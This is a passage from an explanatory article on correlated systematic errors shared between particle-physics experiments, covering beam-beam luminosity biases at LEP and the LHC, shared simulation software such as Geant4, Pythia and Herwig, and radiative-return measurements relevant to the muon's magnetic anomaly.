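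In the early 1990s all four collaborations installed better luminosity detectors. The experimental uncertainties in their luminosity measurements fell from around one percent to below 0.1 percent, and OPAL reached 0.034 percent. In their joint report on the combined results, the collaborations described the experimental parts of these measurements as "sufficiently different that no correlations are considered to exist", but they treated the uncertainty in the predicted cross-section as shared.

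### The pull of the opposite bunch

The missing error came from the beams. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (Voutsinas, Perez and colleagues, 2019) calculated it for each experiment.

LEP's electrons and positrons travelled in bunches, which in 1994 each held about 128 billion particles and were roughly 10 millimetres long, 0.17 millimetres wide and 0.004 millimetres high. A Bhabha-scattered electron leaves the collision point almost along its original path, so it passes through or close to the oncoming positron bunch. The positrons attract it and bend its path towards the beam axis. Their electric and magnetic forces on it add up, while those from the electron's own bunch nearly cancel. The electron bunch bends the path of the positron from the same event towards the axis in the same way.

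The deflection depends on when the collision happens. If the bunches have only begun to overlap, the electron still has to cross the whole positron bunch. If their centres have passed each other, little charge remains ahead and the electron hardly bends. For OPAL in 1994, the average deflection was 12.8 microradians for electrons near the inner edge of the detector and 11.2 near the outer edge. The inner edge was at an angle of 31.3 milliradians, more than two thousand times the deflection.

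Electrons just outside the inner edge bend inwards and miss the detector. At the outer edge, some electrons that would have missed it bend into it. If the angles of the edges are $\theta_{\min}$ and $\theta_{\max}$ and the deflections there are $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$, the relative change in the count is

$$\frac{\Delta N}{N} = -\frac{2}{\theta_{\min}^{-2}-\theta_{\max}^{-2}}\left(\frac{\delta_{\min}}{\theta_{\min}^{3}}-\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\theta_{\max}^{3}}\right)$$

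With OPAL's values, the detector loses about 0.13 percent of the events at the inner edge and gains about 0.025 percent at the outer edge. The gain is smaller because few particles scatter at the larger angle. Voutsinas and colleagues put the net loss at 0.106 percent, or 0.111 percent after allowing for radiated photons. OPAL therefore underestimated its 1994 luminosity by about three times its stated experimental uncertainty.

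The effect varied from year to year. It was strongest in 1994, when the bunches held more particles and were narrower. Averaged over 1993 to 1995, the errors at the Z peak were:

| Experiment | Detector angles from 1994 (milliradians) | Luminosity too low by | Correction to neutrino number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEPH | 30.4–49.5 | 0.103% | +0.0077 |
| DELPHI | 44.9–113.6 | 0.056% | +0.0042 |
| L3 | 32.0–54.0 | 0.096% | +0.0071 |
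| OPAL | 31.3–51.6 | 0.106% | +0.0079 |
| All four | | 0.097% | +0.0072 |

DELPHI's correction is smaller because its detector began further from the beam, where the same deflection changes the angle by a smaller proportion. Some of the error therefore remained in the differences between the results. DELPHI's neutrino number should have been 0.0037 too high relative to OPAL's, but DELPHI's uncertainty was 0.017, so nobody could have noticed the difference.

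Voutsinas and colleagues revised the combined result to 2.9918 ± 0.0081. About 0.0006 of the increase came from a newer value of the Standard Model ratio and the rest from the corrected luminosity.

### The BHLUMI prediction

The listed error was in the predicted Bhabha cross-section. All four collaborations calculated this cross-section with BHLUMI, an event generator for Bhabha scattering at small angles, though not always with the same version, and ALEPH used a different program, BABAMC, in 1990. For the later data, they put the theoretical uncertainty at 0.061 percent, except for OPAL, which put it at 0.054 percent because it had already corrected for one effect that BHLUMI left out. Multiplied by the factor of 7.5, an uncertainty of 0.061 percent becomes 0.0046 in the neutrino number. According to *Theoretical error of luminosity cross section at LEP*, the theoretical error dominated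 the total luminosity error.

Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, recalculated the cross-section with better theory and data. Janot had also worked on the beam study, and Jadach was one of BHLUMI's developers. They made three corrections:

- **Z exchange.** An electron and a positron can scatter by exchanging a Z instead of a photon. Some of the data from before 1993 depended on an older approximation for this. The correction reached 0.1 percent for some early detectors but hardly affected the final average, because those data carried little weight.
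- **Vacuum polarization.** The exchanged photon can briefly turn into a pair of charged particles, which changes the strength of the force. Physicists need measurements of hadron production at lower energies to calculate the part that involves quarks, and these had improved greatly since the 1990s. The new values lowered the cross-section by about 0.02 percent for most of the later data.
- **Extra particle pairs.** Bhabha scattering sometimes produces an additional pair of light particles, and related quantum effects alter the rate even when no pair emerges. Together these lowered the cross-section by 0.03 to 0.05 percent. This was the correction that OPAL had already applied to its later data.

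In total the prediction fell by about 0.048 percent. A lower predicted cross-section means that the same number of Bhabha events corresponds to a higher luminosity, so this error had the same direction as the one from the beams. Janot and Jadach applied the corrections in steps:

| Step | Neutrino number |
|---|---|
| Original LEP average, before rounding of intermediate values | 2.9846 ± 0.0082 |
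| Newer Standard Model ratio | 2.9856 ± 0.0081 |
| Z exchange | 2.9857 ± 0.0080 |
| Extra particle pairs | 2.9875 ± 0.0078 |
| Vacuum polarization | 2.9893 ± 0.0074 |
| Pull of the opposite bunch | 2.9963 ± 0.0074 |

The final value is half a standard deviation below three. Karlen (2020) quotes both this value and the original in *Number of Light Neutrino Types from Collider Experiments*, a review for the Particle Data Group, which compiles the field's reference values.

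The published result rose by 0.0123. Rounding and the newer ratio account for 0.0016 of this, and the two luminosity errors for 0.0107, which is nearly twice the 0.006 spread between the original four results. The experiments agreed slightly less well after the corrections. The revised results are 2.9994 for ALEPH, 2.9949 for DELPHI, 2.9921 for L3 and 2.9950 for OPAL, a spread of 0.0073. Chi-squared, calculated as before, rose from about 0.14 to 0.18. Agreement between the experiments therefore gave no reason to prefer the corrected luminosity values.

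The theoretical corrections to BHLUMI raised the neutrino number by 0.0037, which is within the 0.0046 uncertainty that the collaborations had allowed. They had allowed nothing for the pull of the bunches, which shifted the average by 0.0070, about 85 percent of the total uncertainty.

### Why the error went unnoticed

Physicists at LEP knew that the bunches exerted forces on each other, known as beam-beam effects, and used the deflection of one beam by the other to keep the bunches aligned. Physicists at the LHC also have to allow for these effects when calibrating luminosity. As far as Voutsinas and colleagues know, however, none of the four LEP collaborations allowed for the effect of a bunch on the particles they were counting.

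Physicists first noticed the effect in design work for the International Linear Collider, a proposed machine whose much denser bunches would make the deflection harder to overlook. *Luminosity measurement at ILC* (2013) estimates that the deflection would bias the luminosity there by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. For those studies, physicists extended a simulation program called Guinea-Pig to follow Bhabha particles through the colliding bunches. The original program dates from the mid-1990s, when LEP was finishing its work at the Z peak.

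*Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at FCC-ee* (2019) gives a target luminosity precision of 0.01 percent for another proposed machine, the electron-positron version of the Future Circular Collider. This is three times better than OPAL's experimental uncertainty. While working out the bias for that machine, Voutsinas, Perez and their colleagues realised that it had already been significant at LEP.

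LEP's early measurements were also too imprecise for the effect to matter. In *Electroweak parameters of the Z° resonance and the standard model* (1992), the four collaborations combined their first two years of data and obtained a neutrino number of 3.00 ± 0.05, so an error of 0.007 would have been trivial. It became important only after new detectors and more data had reduced the other errors.

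The detectors' design didn't prevent this error either. Each collaboration required one particle of a Bhabha pair to hit a narrow range of angles on one side and accepted its partner in a wider range on the other. This greatly reduces errors from misalignment or radiated photons, which tend to increase one particle's angle and decrease the other's. But the bunches bend both particles inwards, so the change in the narrow range doesn't average out.

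Voutsinas and colleagues considered two ways to look for the effect in the LEP data. The bunches were much wider than high, so their field was stronger above and below the beam than at the sides. An electron leaving horizontally should therefore bend about 30 percent less than one leaving vertically, and the Bhabha rate should vary slightly around the beam. But even with the data from all four experiments, the expected signal would be only 0.8 standard deviations.

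The other test uses the collision's position along the beam. Electrons from one end of the collision region cross more of the positron bunch than those from the other end, so the detector should lose more of them. The expected asymmetry is about 0.03 percent, which would be a 1.4 standard deviation effect in the combined data. Neither test could confirm the effect or rule it out.

The correction therefore depends on calculation. A separate numerical calculation of the force agreed with Guinea-Pig's average deflection to within 0.4 percent, but both used bunch sizes and charges from the same LEP records and measurements, so the agreement mainly tests the computation. Voutsinas and colleagues separately estimated that errors in the bunch size and charge would each change the correction by about 2 percent. They added a 5 percent uncertainty for details of the detectors that only the original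 collaborations could study properly. The total uncertainty is about 6 percent of the correction, or 0.0004 in the neutrino number, so only a serious mistake in the physics could remove the shift. The basic electromagnetism is well established, but a direct measurement at a future collider would still be useful.

The Standard Model predicts exactly three neutrinos, and the result was only 1.9 standard deviations below that, too little to show that anything was wrong. Another method, which counts events where only a single photon is visible, gave 3.00 ± 0.08, according to Karlen. That result was ten times less precise than the main one, and it also depends on the luminosity because it too comes from measuring a cross-section.

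### The beam energy

The collaborations also used the same beam energy values to measure the mass of the Z, so an error in those values would shift all four measured masses by a similar amount. They listed this error from the beginning. In the 1992 combination, each collaboration's own uncertainty on the mass was 9 or 10 MeV, but the shared uncertainty from the energy scale was 20 MeV. The combined mass was 91.175 GeV, with an uncertainty of 21 MeV, almost all of it from the shared error.

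To measure the beam energy more precisely, LEP physicists used the spin of the electrons. The spins of the circulating particles gradually line up with the magnetic field that bends the beam. If something tilts them, they precess, or wobble, and the number of wobbles per turn is proportional to the beam energy. The physicists applied a weak oscillating magnetic field and varied its frequency until the alignment broke down. From that frequency they worked out the precession rate, and then the beam energy to about 0.2 MeV in 45,000. The technique, called resonant depolarisation, didn't work during normal data taking, so they usually applied it after the experiments had finished with a set of beams. At other times they relied on a model of how the energy changed.

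Some changes in the collision energy were unexpected. The gravity of the Moon and Sun slightly deformed the ring, which shifted the energy by up to 10 MeV in either direction. Rainfall in the Jura mountains and the water level of Lake Geneva also moved the magnets. Nearby electric trains leaked current into the ground, which altered the magnetic field and therefore the energy. The physicists tracked and corrected for these effects, and sent each experiment a new energy value every 15 minutes.

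The shared energy uncertainty on the Z mass had fallen to 1.7 MeV by the 2006 joint report. Janot and Jadach's updated combination gives a mass of 91.1875 GeV, with a total uncertainty of 2.1 MeV. This mass is 12.5 MeV above the 1992 value, well within the 20 MeV that the collaborations had allowed for error in the energy scale.

The physicists could test their energy model against independent measurements made by resonant depolarisation, and the model's errors showed up as differences from the measured energy. They had no comparable check on the luminosity, because all four experiments used Bhabha scattering to measure it.

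## The luminosity correction used by all LHC experiments

Unlike their predecessors at LEP, the LHC collaborations knew that the forces between colliding bunches were distorting their luminosity measurements. From 2013 they all corrected for these forces with the same method, which underestimated part of the effect. The resulting luminosity error was roughly 1 percent and was in the same direction in every experiment.

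### The van der Meer scan

Protons are composite particles, and physicists can't predict any convenient reaction between them as accurately as Bhabha scattering. At the LHC they therefore work out the luminosity from the beams themselves. If two bunches with $n_1$ and $n_2$ protons collide head-on, their luminosity is

$$L = \frac{f\,n_1 n_2}{2\pi\,\Sigma_x \Sigma_y}$$

Here $f$ is the number of turns a bunch makes per second, about 11,245. $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the overlap widths, which combine the sizes of the two bunches in the horizontal and vertical directions.

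To measure these widths, physicists use a method that Simon van der Meer invented in 1968 for an earlier CERN collider. Operators move the beams apart in steps, first in one direction and then in the other, while a detector records the collision rate $R$ at each separation $\Delta$. The rate is highest when the beams are head-on and falls almost to zero at the ends of the scan. The overlap width is the area under this curve divided by its height:

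$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\int R(\Delta)\,d\Delta}{R(0)}$$

The method works for bunches of any shape. Balagura (2021), in *Van der Meer scan luminosity measurement and beam–beam correction*, explains that sweeping one beam across the other in effect spreads it into a uniform sheet, so its original profile doesn't affect the result. However, using just one horizontal and one vertical scan requires the bunches' horizontal and vertical profiles to be independent. This is nearly true at the LHC, and physicists correct for the remaining dependence.

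The detectors that count the collisions, called luminometers, each register only some of them. The purpose of the scan is to find a luminometer's visible cross-section, the cross-section for collisions that it registers:

$$\sigma_{\text{vis}} = \mu\,\frac{2\pi\,\Sigma_x \Sigma_y}{n_1 n_2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of collisions it registers each time two bunches meet head-on. With 85 billion protons per bunch and overlap widths of 137 micrometres, which are realistic values for 2018, and half a registered collision per crossing, $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ is about 82 millibarns. For the rest of the year, physicists divide the luminometer's rate by this number to get the luminosity.

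If $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ is too high, the calculated luminosity is too low by the same percentage. The collaborations usually scan only once a year for each type of beam, so the same error affects a whole year's data. They also scan in unusual conditions, with wide, well-separated bunches and about half a collision per crossing, compared with about 55 in ordinary running in 2018.

### Two effects that partly cancel

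During a scan, the bunches repel each other because both are positively charged. When they pass side by side, each deflects the other by an angle

$$\theta = \frac{2 r_0 n}{\gamma}\,\frac{1 - e^{-\delta^2/2\Sigma^2}}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between them, $n$ is the number of protons in the other bunch, $\gamma$ is the ratio of a proton's energy to its rest energy, and $r_0$ is a constant, $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$ metres. Since the bunches circulate and meet again on every turn, the deflection settles into a steady displacement at the collision point:

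$$d = \frac{\beta^*\,\theta}{2\tan(\pi Q)}$$

Here $\beta^*$ describes how the magnets focus the beam at that point, and $Q$, the tune, is the number of sideways oscillations a proton makes per turn. With the 2018 values ($\beta^*$ of 19.2 metres and a horizontal tune of 64.31), each beam moves by up to 0.8 micrometres, so the true separation is up to 1.6 micrometres larger than the operators intended.

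If physicists plot the rate against the intended separation, the curve is too narrow. Over the whole scan in this example, each overlap width comes out 0.7 to 0.8 percent too small, and $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ about 1.5 percent too small. *Impact of Beam-Beam Effects on Absolute Luminosity Calibrations* (Babaev, Barklow and colleagues, 2023) gives the necessary correction as 1.4 to 2.8 percent for typical scans and calls this effect the orbit shift.

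The other effect, optical distortion, changes the shape of the bunches, because each bunch acts as a lens on the protons of the other. The force alone would spread the protons out, but with the tunes chosen for the LHC, the bunches end up slightly smaller where they collide, which raises the head-on rate. At large separations, the lens also changes the outer parts of the bunches, which still overlap, and this makes the curve too wide. Both changes make $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ too large, so this correction has the opposite sign to the one for the orbit shift.

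*Precision luminosity measurement in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) gives corrections to $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ for the 2017 scans of +1.71 percent for the orbit shift and -1.08 percent for the optical distortion. These partly cancel, leaving a net correction of +0.63 percent, so an error in either one causes a proportionally larger error in the net correction.

### The linear approximation

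According to Balagura, the four main LHC experiments did not correct for these effects in the collider's first years because the calculation was too complex. Physicists proposed a method in 2012, and all the LHC collaborations adopted it from 2013. The method used a formula to calculate the orbit shift and MAD-X, a general program for accelerator design, to calculate the optical distortion.

The MAD-X calculation treated the opposing bunch as a simple lens, giving every proton, at each separation, the focusing that applies at the centre of its bunch. The calculated optical correction was only 0.2 to 0.4 percent, much smaller than the one for the orbit shift, so physicists considered the approximation good enough. But the force is proportional to distance only near the centre of a bunch. When the beams are far apart, most collisions involve protons from the edges, where the focusing is quite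 different. Babaev and colleagues write that the limitations of the MAD-X approach "may not have been fully appreciated".

Balagura wrote a new simulation, B\*B, that uses the exact force. Its results differed from the old ones by about 1 percent, depending on the beam parameters, and he concluded that all LHC cross-section measurements made after 2012 needed to account for the change.

If the optical correction for CMS in 2017 had been 0.2 to 0.4 percent instead of 1.08, the net correction would have been 1.3 to 1.5 percent instead of 0.63. The resulting overcorrection of 0.7 to 0.9 percent is slightly larger than the error from making no correction. The linear method accounted for too little of the optical effect but most of the opposing one, which removed much of their natural cancellation.

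The improved correction therefore lowers $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$, raises the luminosity and lowers the measured cross-sections. (*Beam-beam interaction-induced bias to precision luminosity measurement*, a conference paper by Wańczyk, Buffat and colleagues, gives the shift in integrated luminosity as about -1 percent. That sign is correct for $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$, but the luminosity should rise.) For the Z cross-section that CMS measured at 13 TeV, a 1 percent shift is slightly larger than the total systematic uncertainty excluding luminosity, but less than half the luminosity uncertainty.

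Later work partly offset the change. Most bunches collide at more than one place on the ring, and the extra collisions alter their tunes, which weakens the optical distortion. Wańczyk and colleagues estimate that allowing for this changes the luminosity scale by about 0.4 percent under typical conditions.

### Testing the new correction

Babaev and colleagues compared B\*B with a second simulation, COMBI. In B\*B, one bunch changes shape while the other provides a fixed field. COMBI lets both bunches change and recalculates their fields on every turn. Even with forces stronger than those in a calibration scan, the two simulations gave luminosity scales within 0.04 percent of each other.

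This agreement is good evidence that neither program has a serious coding error and that the fixed field in B\*B introduces little error. It doesn't test the inputs, because both programs used the same tunes, focusing and bunch shapes. Babaev and colleagues found that the tunes were the largest source of uncertainty. An error of 0.002 in the tunes would change $\sigma_{\text{vis}}$ by 0.20 to 0.26 percent, and the two simulations would still agree. For the strongest forces in the 13 TeV scans, they put the total uncertainty at 0.32 to 0.46 percent, roughly half of the correction.

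An experiment in July 2022 tested more of the physics. LHC physicists kept the beams head-on at ATLAS while they separated them at CMS. The ATLAS luminosity changed by 2.35 ± 0.18 percent, which Wańczyk and colleagues found consistent with COMBI. The physicists had adjusted the ring beforehand to make the effect about three times larger than usual, because it would otherwise have been hard to measure. However, they ran the test at a collision energy of 0.9 TeV, and this measurement covered only the influence of one collision point on another, not the full distortion of a scan.

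*First measurements of beam-beam effects in beam-separation, luminosity-calibration scans at the LHC* (March 2026) reports the first experimental validation of the model under calibration conditions. The measurements agreed well with the simulations, and the paper concludes that they justify the new correction strategy. By then, the experiments had been correcting their luminosity for more than a decade.

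### Shared and private parts of the calibration

ATLAS and CMS still share much of this calibration. They use the same scan method and correct for the same forces with the same simulations. Babaev and colleagues also gave all the LHC collaborations a table of coefficients for calculating the optical correction without running a simulation for every scan. A joint working group on luminosity helps spread such methods.

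The charge in the beams is another shared input. A current transformer around the beam pipe measures the total charge to 0.2 percent, and a faster instrument measures each bunch's share. Both instruments belong to the LHC rather than to an experiment. They also detect protons outside the main bunches that contribute nothing to the collisions. Physicists subtract this stray charge using another LHC instrument, which measures the light the beams emit. In the 2017 scans, all 32 bunch pairs that collided at CMS also collided at ATLAS.

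Each experiment has its own luminometers. CMS uses several, including part of a calorimeter near the beam, small silicon telescopes, and the pixel detector at the centre of the experiment. Its physicists compare them with each other and with the rate of Z bosons to see whether any of them drifts during the year. They also use the CMS tracker to check how far the magnets move the beams. Each collaboration subtracts the background in its own luminometers and fits its own scan curves, although different collaborations may fit similar functions.

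The uncertainties that CMS assigned for 2017 give an idea of the relative sizes:

| Part of the calibration | Where it comes from | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Beam-beam correction | Common simulations and LHC beam settings | 0.29% |
| Total beam charge | LHC current transformer | 0.2% |
| Stray charge | LHC light monitor, with a check at LHCb | 0.06% |
| Drift of the beams during scans | LHC position monitors, analysed by CMS | 0.09% |
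| Background in the luminometers | CMS | 0.07% |

Comparing several luminometers in one experiment is a good way to find a faulty one, but it can't reveal an error in the beam-beam correction or the beam charge, because such an error changes the visible cross-section of every luminometer by the same percentage.

### A correlation of 0.1

The ATLAS and CMS Collaborations had to put a number on this sharing when they combined their measurements of top-quark pairs at 7 and 8 TeV. In *Combination of inclusive top-quark pair production cross-section measurements* (2023), they divided each luminosity uncertainty into parts:

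| | ATLAS, 7 TeV | CMS, 7 TeV | ATLAS, 8 TeV | CMS, 8 TeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total luminosity uncertainty | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| From van der Meer scans | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| From monitoring after the scans | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Shared between ATLAS and CMS | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The shared part belongs to the scan uncertainty. It covers the device that measures bunch charge, the common beam-beam simulation, and the models that physicists fit to the scan curves. The correlation coefficient is the product of the shared parts divided by the product of the totals. At 8 TeV, for example, it is

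$$r = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{1.9 \times 2.6} = 0.085$$

At 7 TeV the collaborations obtained 0.065, and they rounded both values to 0.1.

Such a low coefficient might suggest that a shared error hardly mattered. In fact it is low because the private uncertainties were large. A shared error of 1 percent would be 1.4 to 2 times the listed shared parts, which also had to cover the bunch charge and the fitted models. The allowance was therefore too small for an error of this size, though not absurdly so. (Balagura's figure of 1 percent depends on the beam conditions, so the actual shift in the 7 and 8 TeV data may have been different.)

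The total uncertainty was still large enough to cover an error of 1 percent, because luminosity contributed 1.7 percent to the uncertainty of each combined cross-section. Most of that 1.7 percent came from uncertainties specific to each experiment, which the collaborations had included for other reasons. If they had set the shared part at 1 percent in each experiment and kept the same totals, the correlation coefficients would have been about 0.25 at 7 TeV and 0.2 at 8 TeV. They tried raising the coefficient to 0.25 and reported that the total uncertainty changed by only 0.15 percent.

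As at LEP, comparing the experiments would not have revealed the error. But the LEP error budgets left out the pull of the bunches, whereas the LHC collaborations had listed the beam-beam correction and its source, and recognised that it was common to them all. Their error came from relying on an approximation that made one part of the correction several times too small.

### Beam-gas imaging at LHCb

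LHCb, an LHC experiment that specialises in particles containing heavy quarks, can also calibrate luminosity without moving the beams. Its physicists inject a little gas into the beam pipe and record collisions between the protons and the gas. A precise detector close to the beams locates each collision, and the collision points together form an image of each bunch. The physicists use the images of two colliding bunches to calculate how much the bunches overlap.

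Beam-gas imaging can be done with the beams head-on, so there is no scan curve for the forces between bunches to distort. Babaev and colleagues point out that the beam-beam correction is needed only for scans, because the bias comes from how these forces change with beam separation. Beam-gas imaging should therefore avoid the error in the linear approximation, and comparing its results with those of a van der Meer scan could in principle reveal that error.

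The comparison would need to be very precise, but the gas provides relatively few collisions, and the detector's resolution is comparable to the width of the bunches, so physicists have to remove its blurring from the images. Balagura expects the imaging methods to be about as accurate as van der Meer scans, whose accuracy ranged from 0.7 percent to a few percent when he wrote. Two methods with uncertainties of about 1 percent each would differ by about 1.4 percent just from errors they don't share, so a bias of 1 percent would be hard to recognise.

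Beam-gas imaging also isn't fully separate from the other calibrations. To get a luminosity, physicists multiply the overlap of the bunches by the numbers of protons, which still depend on the LHC's charge instruments. If the total charge were wrong, imaging and scans would give the same wrong luminosity. LHCb's gas collisions do provide a check on the stray charge, which CMS used in its own calibration. Both LHCb and CMS have also used a related technique, beam-beam imaging, but it takes its images while one beam sweeps across the other, so it is still subject to beam-beam distortion.

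### Current precision

CMS originally aimed for a luminosity uncertainty of 5 percent. *Precision luminosity measurement in proton-proton collisions* reports 0.73 percent for the CMS 13 TeV data from 2015 to 2018 and describes this as the most precise result at any collider with bunched hadron beams. ATLAS had reached 0.83 percent for the same years. Both results use the improved beam-beam correction. The uncertainty can be larger for more recent data, and was 1.4 percent in the CMS Z cross-section measurement from 2022.

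The private uncertainties, now 0.73 percent, are too small to cover a shared error of 1 percent. The known shared errors also matter more than they did at 7 and 8 TeV. CMS assigns an uncertainty of 0.29 percent to the beam-beam correction and 0.2 percent to the beam charge, which combine to 0.35 percent if they are independent. If the ATLAS values are similar, these two sources alone give a correlation of about 0.2 between the experiments, twice the value in the top-quark combination. CMS also treats the beam-beam uncertainty as fully correlated between 2017 and 2018, so averaging the two years does not reduce it.

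ATLAS and CMS want a total luminosity uncertainty of 1 percent at the High-Luminosity LHC. This upgrade will produce many more collisions per crossing, which will make the luminometers harder to keep accurate, so the experiments have set a target of about 0.6 percent for the van der Meer calibration.

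## Simulation software shared between experiments

A fault in shared simulation software can affect each experiment differently, because each collaboration applies the software to its own detector and its own selection of events. The fault can shift one result by several percent and leave another almost unchanged, whereas an error in the luminosity changes every cross-section by the same percentage. It may then show up as a difference between experiments, but its effect on each of them is hard to calculate.

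### Geant4

Geant4, the toolkit that ATLAS and CMS use for detector simulation, was first released in 1998. LHCb also uses it, as do BABAR in California, BESIII in Beijing and Belle II in Japan, which study electron-positron collisions. Each collaboration describes its detector to the program as a set of volumes with given shapes and materials. Geant4 then moves particles through these volumes in steps.

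At each step, the program draws a random distance for every process that could happen to the particle, such as a collision with a nucleus. If the particle travels a distance $\lambda$ on average before the process occurs, the program uses

$$d = -\lambda \ln u$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A pion (a light particle made of a quark and an antiquark) travels about 20 centimetres through iron before it hits a nucleus, so a random number of 0.3 gives a distance of 24 centimetres. The process with the shortest distance happens first, unless the particle reaches the edge of the volume before that. Along the step, Geant4 subtracts the energy that the particle loses by knocking electrons out of atoms, and it bends the path to allow for magnetic fields and many small deflections. If a collision produces new particles, the program follows each of them in the same way until they stop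 or leave the detector. The energy they deposit in the sensitive volumes becomes the simulated signal.

Physicists understand the electromagnetic processes well, but they can't calculate exactly what happens when a pion hits an iron nucleus. Geant4 offers several approximate models for such collisions, each suited to a range of energies. A physics list specifies which particles, processes and models a simulation uses. At low energies, one common list, FTFP_BERT, uses the Bertini cascade, which treats the collision as a series of smaller collisions with single protons and neutrons. At a few GeV it switches to a model in which the colliding particles form strings that break up into new particles. ATLAS and CMS both adopted versions of this list. Their calorimeters, which measure energy by absorbing particles, have very different designs, but the simulated particle showers inside them come from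 the same nuclear models.

To check the models, collaborations place part of their detector in a test beam of particles of known type and energy, then compare the signals with the simulation. Before the LHC started, ATLAS and CMS tests showed that the physics lists then in use produced pion and proton showers that were too short and too narrow. Lists that included the Bertini cascade were more accurate, and both collaborations switched to one of these. Comparing ATLAS with CMS would have been a poor way to find the fault, because it affected both simulations in the same direction. With the test beam as an outside reference, each collaboration could find it on its own.

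Once an experiment is running, its physicists also use control samples, which are real events whose content they know independently. ATLAS and CMS, for example, use muon pairs from Z decays to check efficiencies. Another example comes from BABAR, where pions sometimes interacted in the calorimeter and produced signals that looked like photons. In *Measurement of additional radiation in the initial-state-radiation processes*, Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2023) found 21.5 ± 3.5 percent more of these fake photons in the data than in the Geant4 simulation, and corrected for the excess. The size of the excess probably depends on BABAR's calorimeter and reconstruction software as well as on Geant4's nuclear models, so it can't simply be applied to other experiments.

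Such a correction replaces a shared prediction with one experiment's own measurement. This lowers the correlation with other experiments, although the limited size of the control sample adds a statistical error. But the correction only covers the particles and energies in the sample. Physicists still rely on Geant4, for example, to get from single pions in a test beam to the mixture of particles in a jet, and an error in that step could affect every experiment that uses the software.

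### Pythia and Herwig

Event generators are harder to test in this way, because nobody can make a beam of free quarks. Pythia and Herwig, two of the most widely used generators at the LHC, both start from the central collision between two quarks or gluons, which a separate program such as POWHEG may supply. They then simulate the outgoing quarks and gluons in two stages, the parton shower and hadronisation.

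In the parton shower, a quark radiates gluons, which can radiate more gluons or split into pairs of quarks. The generator works downwards from violent emissions to gentle ones. If $t$ measures the violence of an emission (roughly, its momentum squared), the probability that nothing happens between the starting value $t_0$ and a lower value $t$ is

$$\Delta = \exp\left(-\int_t^{t_0}\frac{dt'}{t'}\int dz\,\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}\,P(z)\right)$$

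Here $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the strong force, and $P(z)$ describes how the two resulting particles share the momentum, with a fraction $z$ going to one of them. The program sets $\Delta$ equal to a random number and solves for $t$, much as Geant4 draws the distance to the next collision. It produces an emission at that point and repeats the calculation from there until the momentum has fallen to about 1 GeV. Below that, $\alpha_s$ is too large for this kind of calculation.

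For hadronisation, Pythia uses the string model that Boge describes, in which a new quark and antiquark form wherever the string breaks. Herwig uses the cluster model, which splits the remaining gluons into quark-antiquark pairs, groups neighbouring quarks and antiquarks into clusters, and lets each cluster decay, usually into two particles. The two programs also order shower emissions differently, Herwig by angle and Pythia by transverse momentum.

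Physicists include the difference between results from the two programs in many LHC error budgets, such as those for the mass of the top quark. But this difference is a crude estimate of the simulation error, even if the two programs' errors are independent. If each error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the results will differ by less than $\sigma/2$ more than a quarter of the time.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Both showers include only the largest effects of repeated emission and simplify the treatment of colour, the charge on which the strong force acts. The developers of both programs fitted the hadronisation parameters largely to Z decays recorded at LEP, and both programs assume hadronisation works much the same way in proton collisions. If that assumption fails, the two predictions could agree and both be wrong. The comparison can also exaggerate the uncertainty,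 because it changes the shower, the hadronisation and the fitted parameters at once. It can also do so because other data may already rule out one of the predictions.

### The muon's magnetic anomaly

Physicists could directly measure the radiation that the generator PHOKHARA simulates, because it consists of photons instead of gluons. Several experiments have used PHOKHARA to measure how often electrons and positrons annihilate into pairs of pions. These measurements matter mainly because theorists need them to predict the muon's magnetic moment.

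A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength physicists express as a number $g$. The simplest theory gives exactly 2, but interactions with short-lived particles around the muon raise $g$ by about 0.1 percent. The magnetic anomaly is $a_\mu = (g-2)/2$. Experiments have measured it to about one part in ten million, and a difference from the Standard Model prediction could be a sign of unknown particles.

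Theorists can calculate most of the anomaly directly. The main difficulty is hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a photon briefly turns into particles made of quarks. The traditional solution is to calculate its effect from measurements of electron-positron collisions that produce the same particles. For pion pairs, the contribution is

$$a_\mu^{\pi\pi} = \frac{1}{4\pi^3}\int K(s')\,\sigma_{\pi\pi}(s')\,ds'$$

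where $\sigma_{\pi\pi}$ is the cross-section for making a pion pair, $s'$ is the square of the pair's total energy, and $K$ is a known function that gives more weight to low energies. If the cross-section is 1 percent too low at every energy, so is the contribution. Pion pairs supply 73 percent of the leading hadronic term.

The other approach, lattice QCD, calculates this term from the theory of the strong force by simulating space and time as a grid of points. In 2023 the measured anomaly was about five standard deviations above a prediction that used collision data. The disagreement disappeared when the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, an international group of theorists and experimenters, based its 2025 prediction on an average of lattice calculations, according to *Radiative return at NLOPS accuracy* (Budassi, Carloni Calame and colleagues, 2026). *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon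 in the Standard Model* (2025), which presents that prediction, does not explain why the lattice results differ from those based on collision data, or why the collision experiments disagree with each other.

### Radiative return

An experiment can measure the pion cross-section at different energies by changing the energy of the beams, as CMD-3 did in Novosibirsk. BABAR, BESIII and the Italian experiment KLOE instead kept the beam energy fixed and used radiative return. Sometimes an electron or positron emits a photon just before colliding, which leaves less energy for the pions. If the total collision energy is $\sqrt{s}$ and the photon carries away $E_\gamma$, then

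$$s' = s\left(1 - \frac{2E_\gamma}{\sqrt{s}}\right)$$

The most important pion pairs have an energy near 0.77 GeV, where the cross-section peaks because of a short-lived particle called the rho. To leave a pair with this energy, the photon must carry away about 5.3 GeV at BABAR, 1.8 GeV at BESIII and 0.22 GeV at KLOE.

To get from the number of events to the pion cross-section, physicists have to know how often the beams emit such photons. Davier, Hoecker and colleagues (2023), in *Tensions in $e^+e^-\to\pi^+\pi^-(\gamma)$ measurements*, write the calculation as

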